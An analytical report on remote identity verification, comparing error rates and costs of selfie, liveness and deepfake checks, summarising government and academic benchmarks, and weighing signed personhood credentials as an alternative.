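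- **IAL1** requires one piece of evidence, such as a bank or phone account, and a check of the applicant's details against reliable records. Its main purpose is to stop automated mass enrollment. The previous version, from 2017, required no evidence at this level, so older descriptions of IAL1 are out of date.
- **IAL2** requires either one document with a verifiable government signature, such as a chip passport, or two weaker pieces, such as a driver's license and a phone account. The applicant must also prove ownership of each piece. A selfie is one way to do this, but an agent can compare the faces instead, or the provider can mail a code to an address that official records confirm. Mailed codes slow down bulk attacks, though a family member could intercept one.
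- **IAL3** requires a visit in person. The agent may be in the room or on a screen at a kiosk that the provider controls, and the provider must keep a biometric sample, such as a face image.

The guidelines also limit error rates. Face comparison may reject at most one genuine user in 100 and accept at most one impostor in 10,000. Automated document inspection may reject up to one genuine document in ten and accept up to one fake in ten. If the two kinds of rejection are independent, a provider could comply while refusing 10.9% of honest applicants, not counting those refused because of unreadable photos or failed liveness checks.

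The 2025 version added rules against injection attacks and forged media. Providers must look for signs that video is not coming from a real camera, such as virtual-camera software or a program imitating a phone. They must also analyze everything the applicant submits for signs of manipulation, test their detection software on known fakes, and share the results with client services that ask for them. In video calls, agents must watch for clues such as lag and make unpredictable requests, such as having the applicant move an object in front of their face. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, technical proof that the images come from a genuine device.

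Providers must keep the acceptance rate for presentation attacks below 7%. The guidelines set no such limit for injected or forged media, so one provider could let through many more deepfakes than another and both would still comply. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that liveness checks and live document capture cannot stop every attack that uses such media.

### How often honest people fail

The most useful public measurement of false rejections comes from a GSA study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). It analyzed results from 3,991 people GSA recruited between August 2023 and April 2024. Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The study tested complete products, so a rejection could result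 from a blurry photo, the document inspection, the liveness check or the face comparison.

| Product (code name) | Genuine users rejected | Margin for comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points |

The researchers called a product inequitable if its rejection rate for any age, gender, race or skin tone group fell outside the margin around its average. Dingo's rejection rate was above its margin for Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones. Wombat's was below its margin for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The other three products had no group outside the margin.

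That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the margins are wide. Marmot would have passed even if it had rejected 15% of one group, 43% above its average rate. The US guidelines allow face-matching software to perform at most 25% worse for any group than it does overall.

The overall rates could be too high or too low. Fatima and colleagues excluded people who gave up before finishing all five products, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. People without an identity card or a suitable phone could not take part. On the other hand, participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo. Stripe names poor image capture as the most common cause of mistaken rejections, so many people who were rejected might pass on a second try.

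The study also did not publish how many fakes each product caught, so we can't tell whether Hedgehog stopped more of them by rejecting half of its honest users.

Figures from working services are no better. Biometric Update's *Auditor demands better accounting from IRS for biometric identity proofing* quotes a GAO official who put the IRS's pass rate at 70%. Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov's persistent technical issues* reports that Small Business Administration users failed 30% to 40% of the time when creating Login.gov accounts. Some of those who failed were presumably fraudsters, but even if fraudsters made up a third of the failures at the IRS, 22% of honest applicants would have failed.

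### What a refusal costs

In the earlier worked example, losing an honest user cost $50. At Marmot's rejection rate, that comes to $5.25 per genuine applicant if rejected applicants can't retry, which is 3.5 times Stripe's price for the check. Choosing Marmot over Dingo would save $2.65 per applicant, so a service could pay nearly that much more for Marmot and still save money. The example assumed false-rejection rates of 2% to 5%, which look too low for a single attempt.

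Manual review can recover some of these users. If a ten-minute review costs $5 and the service reviews everyone its software rejects, the cost is 53 cents per genuine applicant. If reviewers approve four out of five of the honest people rejected by the software, the loss from refusals falls from $5.25 to $1.05. But reviewers also have to examine the fakes, so the cost rises when there are many of them.

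Some people can't complete the normal process no matter how many times they try. Temoshok and colleagues say that a "trusted referee", an agent with the training and authority to handle exceptions, may be needed for people with disabilities, older and homeless people, people without bank accounts, victims of identity theft and anyone who can't obtain the required documents. These applicants need the most staff time, so a service that counts only its own costs has a reason to leave them out. But if the service is a government benefit, L may be the money an applicant needs for rent.

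### Privacy and anonymity

A thief can steal any document photo that a provider stores. If thieves stole the documents of one user in 200 each year and each theft cost $100 to clear up, the expected cost would be 50 cents per user per year, more than Didit charges for the whole check. Those numbers are hypothetical, but the cost continues for as long as the provider keeps the images. A thief could also use the stolen images to impersonate the victims elsewhere.

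Quickly deleting the images removes most of this risk. IRS and ID.me officials told GAO that they try to limit the information they request and must usually destroy it after use. Taxpayer groups still worry about facial recognition and the amount of data involved, while ID.me staff argue that biometrics prevent more fraud. IAL3, the strongest check, requires a biometric sample that can't be deleted, which creates a lasting privacy risk.

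People who value anonymity may leave before the check begins. Someone who wants to ask a forum about an illness, or describe misconduct at work, may stay silent rather than upload a passport. These people never appear in the false-rejection rate, and the forum's operators may not know they have lost them.

### Is verification getting cheaper?

Automated checks seem to be getting cheaper, though there is little public price history. The annual fee for the top tier of the Social Security lookup was $8.25 million in April 2024, according to BankersOnline's *Social Security changes pricing tiers for verification service*. A year later it was $5.88 million, 29% less. The agency must recover its costs from subscribers, so the fee depends on how many banks sign up as well as on the technology.

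Login.gov's prices have fallen further. Before July 2024, agencies on its pay-per-use plan paid $5 per active verified user, plus sign-in and platform fees. An agency that paid the $5 every year would have spent $25 per user over five years, compared with $7 under the 2024 prices. *Lower pricing effective in July*, a notice to client agencies, announced another cut starting in July 2026 but didn't include the figures.

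Better fakes raise costs by forcing providers to add layers of checks. Liveness and device analysis account for 13 of the 33 cents in Didit's price, and a service that could trust every photo would need neither. So far, these automated layers have not been expensive enough to stop prices from falling. GSA's *Login.gov Strengthens Service for the Public and Agency Partners* (2026) announced both better fraud detection and lower prices. However, a cheaper service may not be as safe. In the July 2026 testimony *Identity Verification*, Cruz Cain told Congress that GSA still needed to address fraud threats and technical problems.

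Verification steps that need people could raise the total cost more. If fakes forced a service to send one applicant in ten to a $7.50 video call, the average cost would rise by 75 cents per applicant, which would cancel out the savings if Stripe halved its $1.50 price. The cost of verifying a person can therefore rise even as software checks get cheaper.

### Verifying once for many services

Reusing a verification could save more than any likely price cut. If ten services share one $1.50 check, each pays 15 cents, and the user photographs their license and risks a false rejection once instead of ten times. With ten separate checks at Marmot's rate, an honest person would have a 67% chance of at least one rejection if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because the same people tend to fail repeatedly, but ten checks would still cause far more trouble than one.

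Login.gov already works this way. The *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025) promises "Proof once, use everywhere" and reports more than 100 million accounts across 54 agencies and states, though not all of those users have verified their identity. In August 2026, the White House ordered federal agencies to use Login.gov for public-facing websites (Nextgov/FCW, *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*, 2026). Login.gov now allows each person only one account verified at IAL2, according to *Next ConMon Meeting*, another notice to agencies. This limit makes Sybil attacks on those agencies harder.

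Sharing a check across services also makes each error more harmful. A thief who passes as someone else once can try every connected service, so H is larger than for a single website, and it makes sense to spend more on the check. An honest person the check wrongly rejects may lose access to all of those services, unless each keeps another way in.

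## How well do liveness checks and deepfake detectors work?

The GSA study reported false rejections but not missed attacks. Other tests report both, usually for one part of the process at a time. In those tests, the best liveness checks stopped nearly all photos, screens and masks held up to a camera. There is much less public evidence on injected video, and it is less encouraging. Software that inspects recordings for signs of AI often fails on fakes from generators newer than its training data.

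### Three kinds of check

A *passive* check analyzes the selfie without asking the user to do anything. Developers train the software on real and fake examples, and it then scores each new image or video by how fake it looks. Signs of a printed photo or a phone screen include paper texture, glare and the edge of the screen. A face swap, in which software replaces the face of the person on camera with someone else's, may leave seams around the new face or make it flicker between frames.

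A bank can also compare the customer's video with the photo on their identity document. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that turns the face in each video frame into a list of numbers representing its identity. The detector then measures how much these numbers change between frames and how far they are from the numbers for the document photo. This method assumes that the document photo is genuine, so it should help more against copies of real people than against an invented person whose forged document shows the same generated face.

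An *active* check gives the user a random instruction to follow within a few seconds, such as turning their head or covering one eye. A prerecorded video can't respond to the instruction, but a live face swap can because it copies the impersonator's movements. The software must therefore also look for glitches that the movement causes.

A *capture-device* check tests whether the video comes from a real camera, without examining the face. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one for websites, developed at the identity-verification company Verigram. The web page asks the camera to switch to various resolutions and frame rates, then records how it responds and how long it takes. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual camera (a program that poses as a camera) often responds almost instantly or reports a change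 it hasn't made.

### Photos, screens and masks

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's first evaluation of passive checks, covered 82 algorithms. One of the best missed almost no printed photos or screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in that part of the test, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*.

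The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run two rounds of tests at a facility in Maryland. In the first, about 660 volunteers took selfies and testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks on six active and 15 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the attacks that used screens and printouts, but the worst missed 88%.

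The median active system accepted only 85% of honest users. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. No active system met DHS's goal of keeping false rejections below 3%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Each attempt took 22 to 40 seconds on average, depending on the system.

The second round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported in March 2026 that eight of the passive systems met the standard for false rejections, but only one met the standard for missed attacks. Three of the active systems met the missed-attack standard. DHS published the results under code names, so the table covers only vendors that identified themselves. Those vendors had good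 results to advertise, so the table shows the top performers. The time for Identy comes from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy (active) | 0% | About 6% | 18.1 seconds |

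The passive time covers only the software's analysis, while the active times include the time the user spends on the check. Even so, Paravision's result shows that a check can be quick and fairly secure against presentation attacks. It also suggests that liveness checks need not cause most of the rejections in a complete identity check. The best product in the GSA study rejected 10.5% of genuine users, and document inspection or blurry photos could account for much of that. In the DHS tests, document validation did worse than liveness checks.

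The variation in error rates between vendors may matter more than the average, because an impersonator who can find out which services use a weak check will go to those first. A service that buys a liveness check without asking for its error rates could get one that stops all attacks or almost none.

### What a certificate covers

Many vendors advertise a pass from a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting defenses against presentation attacks. The standard doesn't set a pass mark. iBeta, a widely used laboratory, sets its own, according to Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*. To pass, a product must detect every attack in the test, but it is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users. Paravision has a commercial reason to prefer the DHS test, in which it did well, but its point about false rejections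 is fair. iBeta's public notice confirms only the pass, so a buyer has to ask the vendor how many genuine users the product rejected.

A check that stops all 300 attacks in a laboratory test could still miss as many as 1% of such attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The larger problem is that the certificate does not cover injection. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) notes that injection through a virtual camera falls outside the scope of ISO/IEC 30107-3. A fully certified product can therefore have no defense against injected video, which need not show any paper, glare or screen edges.

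Good defenses against presentation attacks may encourage injection attacks. Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, said in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best liveness checks easily recognize a fake on a screen. This gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

Europe published the first specification for injection testing, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) excludes presentation attacks, so testing a service against both kinds of attack requires two sets of tests. iBeta began testing products against CEN/TS 18099 in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

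The international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European specification. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* listed it as a working draft in June 2026, with publication planned for 2027. The European Association for Biometrics expects it to give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Another planned standard, ISO/IEC 26655, would cover the testing of deepfake detection in biometric systems, but ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* lists it only as an approved work item, an earlier stage than a working draft.

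A buyer can currently ask for a European injection test but has few published results to compare, and the US guidelines set no limit to use instead.

### The tools impersonators can get

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) surveyed tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media. Of 17 face-swapping tools, five worked in real time, and three of those could feed their output into a verification flow. Only six of the 17 reproduced facial expressions well. Most were made for entertainment or creative work.

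These findings come entirely from the tools' documentation and websites, which may exaggerate what the tools can do. Collection ended in April 2025, so the count of three is probably out of date. The number of capable tools is also a poor measure of the number of capable impersonators, since they can all use the same tool.

The Forum also examined eight tools for injecting video, three of them free and the others priced between about $10 and $3,000. Even the most expensive tool costs only about $3 per attempt over a thousand attempts. Most of the tools had trouble staying in sync with random instructions. Some got past checks that run in a web browser, but they generally failed against modern verification software that checks for tampering with the app or device. A service can therefore reduce its risk by moving the check from its website to an app, though it may lose users who don't want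 to install one.

### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors produce a score, and the service chooses the threshold above which it rejects a user. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine example. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

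Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine users score 0.5 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a fake with a genuine user, so the AUC is 0.75. But to catch both fakes, the service must set its threshold below 0.4 and reject one of the two genuine users.

A high AUC can hide a very poor choice of thresholds. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested their capture-device check on data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, keeping a fifth of the data for the final test. The AUC was above 0.9, which sounds good, but the error rates were much less attractive:

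| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

No ordinary service could reject two-thirds of its customers. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest using the check at a lenient setting, as one of several layers. They also report that a larger training set noticeably improved results, but they give no figures. The results apply to browsers, where a web page can learn less about the device than an app can.

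### Live face swaps in Brno

The October 2026 study by Firc and colleagues is especially useful because it tested injected face swaps in live sessions and reported both kinds of error. Six volunteers at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for a total of 108 sessions. The attacks impersonated 24 people using two publicly available face-swap tools, with 36 sessions for each tool. Each volunteer impersonated people of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch tends to spoil the swap.

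In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions, usually six, in random order. A passive detector that had not been trained on fakes from either tool scored the video throughout. Its AUC was 0.878 while volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the actions.

The results for individual types of action are less impressive:

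| Action | AUC, first tool | AUC, second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Much of the improvement probably came from averaging several actions, because no single type came close to 0.988. The study did not include a longer period of holding still, so some of the gain might come simply from watching the person for longer.

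Covering the face made the second tool's fakes harder to detect. This may be because the researchers ran that tool with a feature that keeps a hand in front of the face looking natural, but they did not test the tool without it. The result was the only difference in the table statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers did not adjust for making eight comparisons. Still, this is plausibly a case where a challenge that exposed older fakes became less useful once toolmakers worked on the problem.

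Attack sessions also typically took about a second longer than genuine ones to satisfy each instruction, and response time alone distinguished the two with a per-session AUC of 0.732. Part of the delay came from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, so faster computers would probably shorten it.

The full system, which combined the detector with other signals and required users to complete every action, missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the 95% ranges would be roughly 0.3% to 10% for missed attacks and 3% to 26% for false rejections, even if every session were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the sessions came from the same six people. Firc and colleagues also excluded sessions that timed out, which in practice would count as false rejections of genuine users or as blocked attacks.

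At the earlier estimate of $29 per attempt, two successes in 72 attempts come to $1,044 per successful fake, plus $200 to collect the money. Given the range for missed attacks, the attempts alone could cost from about $300 to $8,500 per success. An impersonator who practiced against one particular service might succeed more often than the volunteers did.

Adding more checks would raise the impersonator's costs, but it would also reject more honest people. Suppose a service combined the Brno system with the capture-device check at its 10% setting and rejected anyone who failed either. If the errors were independent, the service would miss 0.28% of attacks and reject 24% of genuine users. The errors might not be independent, since an impersonator with good equipment could be more likely to pass both.

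### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 sessions are attacks, a check with the error rates from Brno catches about 97 of the 100 attacks. It also rejects 11.1% of the 9,900 genuine users, or about 1,099 people. Of the 1,196 alarms, 92% are false.

The share depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Attacks among 10,000 sessions | Attacks caught | Genuine users rejected | Alarms that are false |
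|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,109 | 99% |
| 100 | 97 | 1,099 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 972 | 999 | 51% |

Catching the remaining 3% of attacks would barely change the middle row, while reducing false rejections would help much more. If 1% of sessions are attacks, the false-rejection rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Paravision's system did better than that in the DHS test, but against presentation attacks rather than injected face swaps.

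Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the service responds to an alarm. If it turns the person away, and each lost customer costs $50 as in the earlier example, the 1,099 false alarms cost about $55,000, or roughly $570 for each attack stopped. If it instead pays $5 to review each of the 1,196 alarms, and the reviewers decide correctly, the cost falls to about $62 per attack stopped. Under the earlier assumptions, both costs are less than the harm a fake does to a bank ($1,000) but more than the harm it does to a discussion site ($20), so either response is worthwhile only for the bank.

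The reviewers need more evidence than the video. If they can't tell a good fake by looking, they will approve some impersonators and reject some of the honest people the review was meant to help. They could ask for another document, call a known phone number or arrange a visit.

### Detectors on new fakes

Deepfake detectors apply the same kind of passive analysis to any image or recording, such as a clip on social media. The nearly perfect results their makers used to report were a poor guide to performance outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that internet users had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The AUC of freely available detectors, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 45% to 50% lower than on older academic collections, and many did little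 better than guessing.

Commercial products did better, but the best judged only 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio correctly. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. Retraining on part of the new collection raised one free video detector's accuracy to 75% and one free audio detector's to 86%, so much of the commercial advantage may have come from better training data.

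Later benchmarks show that detectors again do worse on newer fakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 fakes from seven recent video generators, all showing people speaking to an audience or camera. The detectors were trained on a collection of face manipulations published in 2019. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier benchmark but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new one. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

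Retraining can fix some of this failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on fakes from one of the new generators, its AUC rose above 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had seen in training. But the result depended on the training fakes. Across all generators, the average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with one training set, hardly changed with another and fell to 0.72 with a third. Defenders therefore can't assume that training a detector on the latest fakes will enable it to detect the next ones.

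People in the same study also had trouble. An estimated 118 participants, mostly from technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and recognized 53% of the new fakes and 76% of the real videos. They recognized only 25% of one generator's fakes, about the same as the 24% of real videos they wrongly called fake. Yet several detectors did relatively well on that generator's fakes, with AUCs of about 0.8. Software can evidently use traces that people don't see, so a human reviewer who overrules a detector because the video looks fine may be making a mistake.

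Default settings cause further errors. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors, including five commercial services, on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult. A program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate on this set, so accuracy alone can mislead. The table shows how the commercial services did at a standard threshold of 0.5.

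| Service | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 98.7% | 14.3% |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0% |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0% |

TruthScan had a higher AUC than Reality Defender but caught less than half as many fakes, because the threshold was too strict for its scores. A customer could catch more fakes by lowering the threshold. A zero in the last column means the service flagged none of the 21 real images, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%. The images were also small and heavily compressed, and a bank can require better ones.

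Google's Gemini, the highest-ranked general-purpose AI model, caught 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagged one of the 21 real images as fake. The free detectors varied widely in accuracy, and several did worse than guessing.

A service that verifies people live has an advantage over one that judges recordings. The freely available generators in the DF26 study took three to 33 minutes on a high-end chip to produce a five-second clip, which is far too slow to respond to an instruction during a live check.

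## Can credentials or a price per identity replace face checks?

Face checks have to improve whenever fakes do, but signed credentials avoid this problem because even a perfect synthetic face doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Credentials can therefore replace most routine face checks, but someone still has to verify the person before issuing the credential, and again if the person loses it. The other main alternative, charging for each identity, can make a large number of fake accounts expensive, but it can't show who anyone is.

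### Why forgery stops paying

An issuer signs a credential with a secret key, a long number that only the issuer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which takes perhaps a tenth of a millisecond. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites a cloud price of 1.6 cents per processor-hour. At that price, a dollar pays for about two billion checks.

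Adler and colleagues base their proposal for personhood credentials on two limits of AI. It can't pass as a person offline, and it can't feasibly forge a digital signature without the key by any known method. A mathematical breakthrough could break a particular signature scheme, but issuers could then switch to another.

Credentials reverse the usual cost gap. Each check costs the defender almost nothing, while the impersonator can't buy a fake that passes, at any price, and has to obtain a genuine credential.

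### One credential from issuance to use

Suppose a state offers a personhood credential to everyone with a tax number, one of the designs Adler and colleagues suggest. A resident named Ana wants to use hers on an anonymous forum.

1. **Enrollment.** Ana's phone generates a secret number and stores it in a protected chip. She proves her identity to the state, which checks that she has no credential yet. The state then signs a scrambled version of her secret, without learning the secret itself.
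2. **Presentation.** The forum sends Ana's phone a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The phone answers with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the forum that Ana holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else.
3. **Account limit.** The phone also computes a pseudonym from Ana's secret and the forum's name. The pseudonym is always the same on this forum, so Ana can't open a second account or come back after a ban. It is different on every other site, so the state and the sites can't link her accounts even if they pool their records.
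4. **Renewal.** The credential expires after a while, and Ana has to show again that she is its rightful holder.

In a toy example of a zero-knowledge proof, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Ana's secret is 7, so her public number is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ (128).

To prove she knows the secret, Ana picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3. Ana answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which she can reduce to 3 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The forum then checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8, so it accepts.

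Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for one challenge, but not for all of them. The forum learns nothing about the 7 because the random 4 hides it. The forum could have made up an equally valid record alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then working backwards to the opening number.

Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the secret by trial and error. They also avoid showing Ana's public number, which would identify her. Her phone instead proves that it holds both a secret and the state's signature on that secret, without revealing either.

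### How impersonators get genuine credentials

An impersonator can try to fool the credential's issuer. If the issuer enrolls people with a remote selfie, the credential is only as reliable as that selfie check. The attempts needed to get one credential would cost about $1,044 at the success rate in the Brno experiment. In-person enrollment should cost an impersonator much more.

Account recovery gives impersonators another chance to fool the issuer. If an issuer uses a selfie check to replace a credential lost with a phone, it brings back the weakness it was trying to avoid. According to Adler and colleagues, easy recovery makes theft less rewarding because the victim soon cancels the stolen credential, but if it is too easy to cancel one credential and get another, people may collect several.

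Impersonators can bypass the issuer by renting credentials from real people. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service accepts the same credential without limit. Workers would verify accounts and hand them to AI systems, much as people now solve CAPTCHAs for bots. If the service allows only one account per person, a farm needs a thousand people for a thousand accounts, and AI doesn't reduce that number.

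In May 2023, CoinDesk reported that traders in China were buying verified accounts on World, a project that enrolls people by scanning their irises, for as little as $30. That price is old and comes from a speculative market, and World has since changed its system. But it is over a hundred times the 26 cents that a US phone verification costs.

The cheapest method therefore depends on the impersonator's goal. Someone who wants many accounts will probably rent credentials. Someone who wants to pass as a particular bank customer can't rent that customer's credential, so they have to steal it, fool the recovery process, or force the customer to use it, which a signature can't reveal.

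The rental price may also fall to whatever the poorest holders will accept. A person who never uses the forum loses little if it bans their credential. If services accept credentials from every country, impersonators will rent them where people charge least, as they already do with phone numbers.

### Four kinds of credential

| Scheme | What holders can prove | Status in December 2026 | Enrollment |
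|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile driver's license | Identity, age, right to drive | In use in some US states | Existing license, often with a selfie |
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Identity, qualifications, other official facts | Late in most member states | National identity system |
| World ID | Being one human, without a name | App in over 150 countries | Iris scan |
| Personhood credential | Being one human, without a name | Proposal | Any method the issuer trusts |

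A **mobile driver's license** is a signed copy of the plastic card, stored on a phone. The state signs a scrambled version of each field separately, so the holder can reveal their age without their address. But the signature stays the same each time, so two websites that compare records can tell that they dealt with the same person. Issuers can make this less likely by giving each phone a batch of single-use copies, but the issuer could still recognize them. Zero-knowledge proofs would fix both problems. In September 2026, World released free software for producing these proofs on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). Total enrollment in mobile licenses is hard to count because each state issues its own.

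The **EU Digital Identity Wallet** is an app for identity cards, driving licenses, disability certificates and education records. EU law gave member states until 24 December 2026 to offer one, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's information system authority (RIA). Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline.

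The two reports may be counting different things, since a wallet can exist before anyone has certified it. RIA says three states had applied for official approval by May 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't release a draft certification scheme for consultation until April, according to Interoperable Europe, and the European Commission was still working on the requirements in December. Czechia plans full public service by early 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia's EUDI Wallet to go live in early 2027*. Enrollment in certified wallets is therefore close to zero, and a European bank can't yet rely on its customers having one.

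**World ID** comes from World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that they are not already enrolled. World reported about 12 million verified people in spring 2025. The app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

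Even World's own product for banks combines credentials with liveness checks, as Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. A bank that worries about stolen or rented phones needs both, because the credential shows that a phone belongs to a verified human, while the liveness check is meant to show that a live person is present.

Adler and colleagues define **personhood credentials** as a set of requirements rather than a product, and any of the other three schemes could in principle be extended to meet them. Ana's credential is one example. The issuer doesn't have to use biometrics, and a service could allow each holder three accounts that nobody can link to each other.

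### What a credential costs

Mobile licenses are usually free to the holder, EU law makes the wallet free for individuals, and World gives many of its users cryptocurrency for joining. Issuers and taxpayers pay instead, and few issuers publish a cost per person.

Enrolling someone in person costs an estimated $25, based on the earlier figures of $5 for a clerk's time and $20 for an hour of the user's time. A selfie check costs about $2.50, including $1 for the user's three minutes. On those costs alone, the credential pays for itself once it has replaced ten selfie checks. If each selfie check also causes $5.25 in losses from false rejections, as it would with the best product in the GSA study, the credential pays for itself after replacing four.

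The savings are smaller if many people don't have the credential. Suppose a service replaces its selfie check with a credential requirement and loses $50 in business for each honest user without one. The selfie check costs the service $6.75 per honest user ($1.50 for the fee and $5.25 from false rejections). Leaving aside any reduction in fraud, requiring a credential is cheaper only if at least 87% of honest users have one.

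Below that level, the service should probably make the credential optional. Impersonators will then choose the selfie check, so the credential won't stop any of them directly. It can still help by reducing the number of honest users who need the other check, which lets the service make that check stricter. If 80% of users present credentials, giving the remaining 20% a $7.50 video call costs an average of $1.50 per user, the same as a selfie check for everyone. The video call would inconvenience one honest user in five.

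### Privacy, exclusion and control

Digital rights groups warn that the EU wallet's safeguards are not ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this tracking risk by preventing anyone from linking people through the credential itself, but a website can still recognize a browser or ask for an email address. Adler and colleagues also worry that a dishonest service could ask users to upload their passports, supposedly to renew a credential. People who don't trust the system may keep quiet even if the cryptography protects their privacy.

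Exclusion is harder to fix with cryptography. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and some 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They argue that credentials could bring some of these people online, particularly if issuers accept evidence other than official documents. They also suggest requiring credentials only for extra features, not for basic access. That would keep the basic service open to people without credentials, but also to fakes.

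Credentials could give issuers and services too much power. An issuer could refuse credentials to dissidents or create fake people for its own use, and a service could make a mistaken ban permanent. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, storing as little data as possible, and having several issuers so that no single one controls access.

Having several issuers would give people a real alternative but weaken security somewhat. If a service accepts five issuers that each allow one credential per person, one person can have five accounts, though this is much less dangerous than having 5,000. The larger problem is that impersonators will choose the least careful issuer. A service has to exclude careless issuers, which gives it some of the power that having several issuers was supposed to spread.

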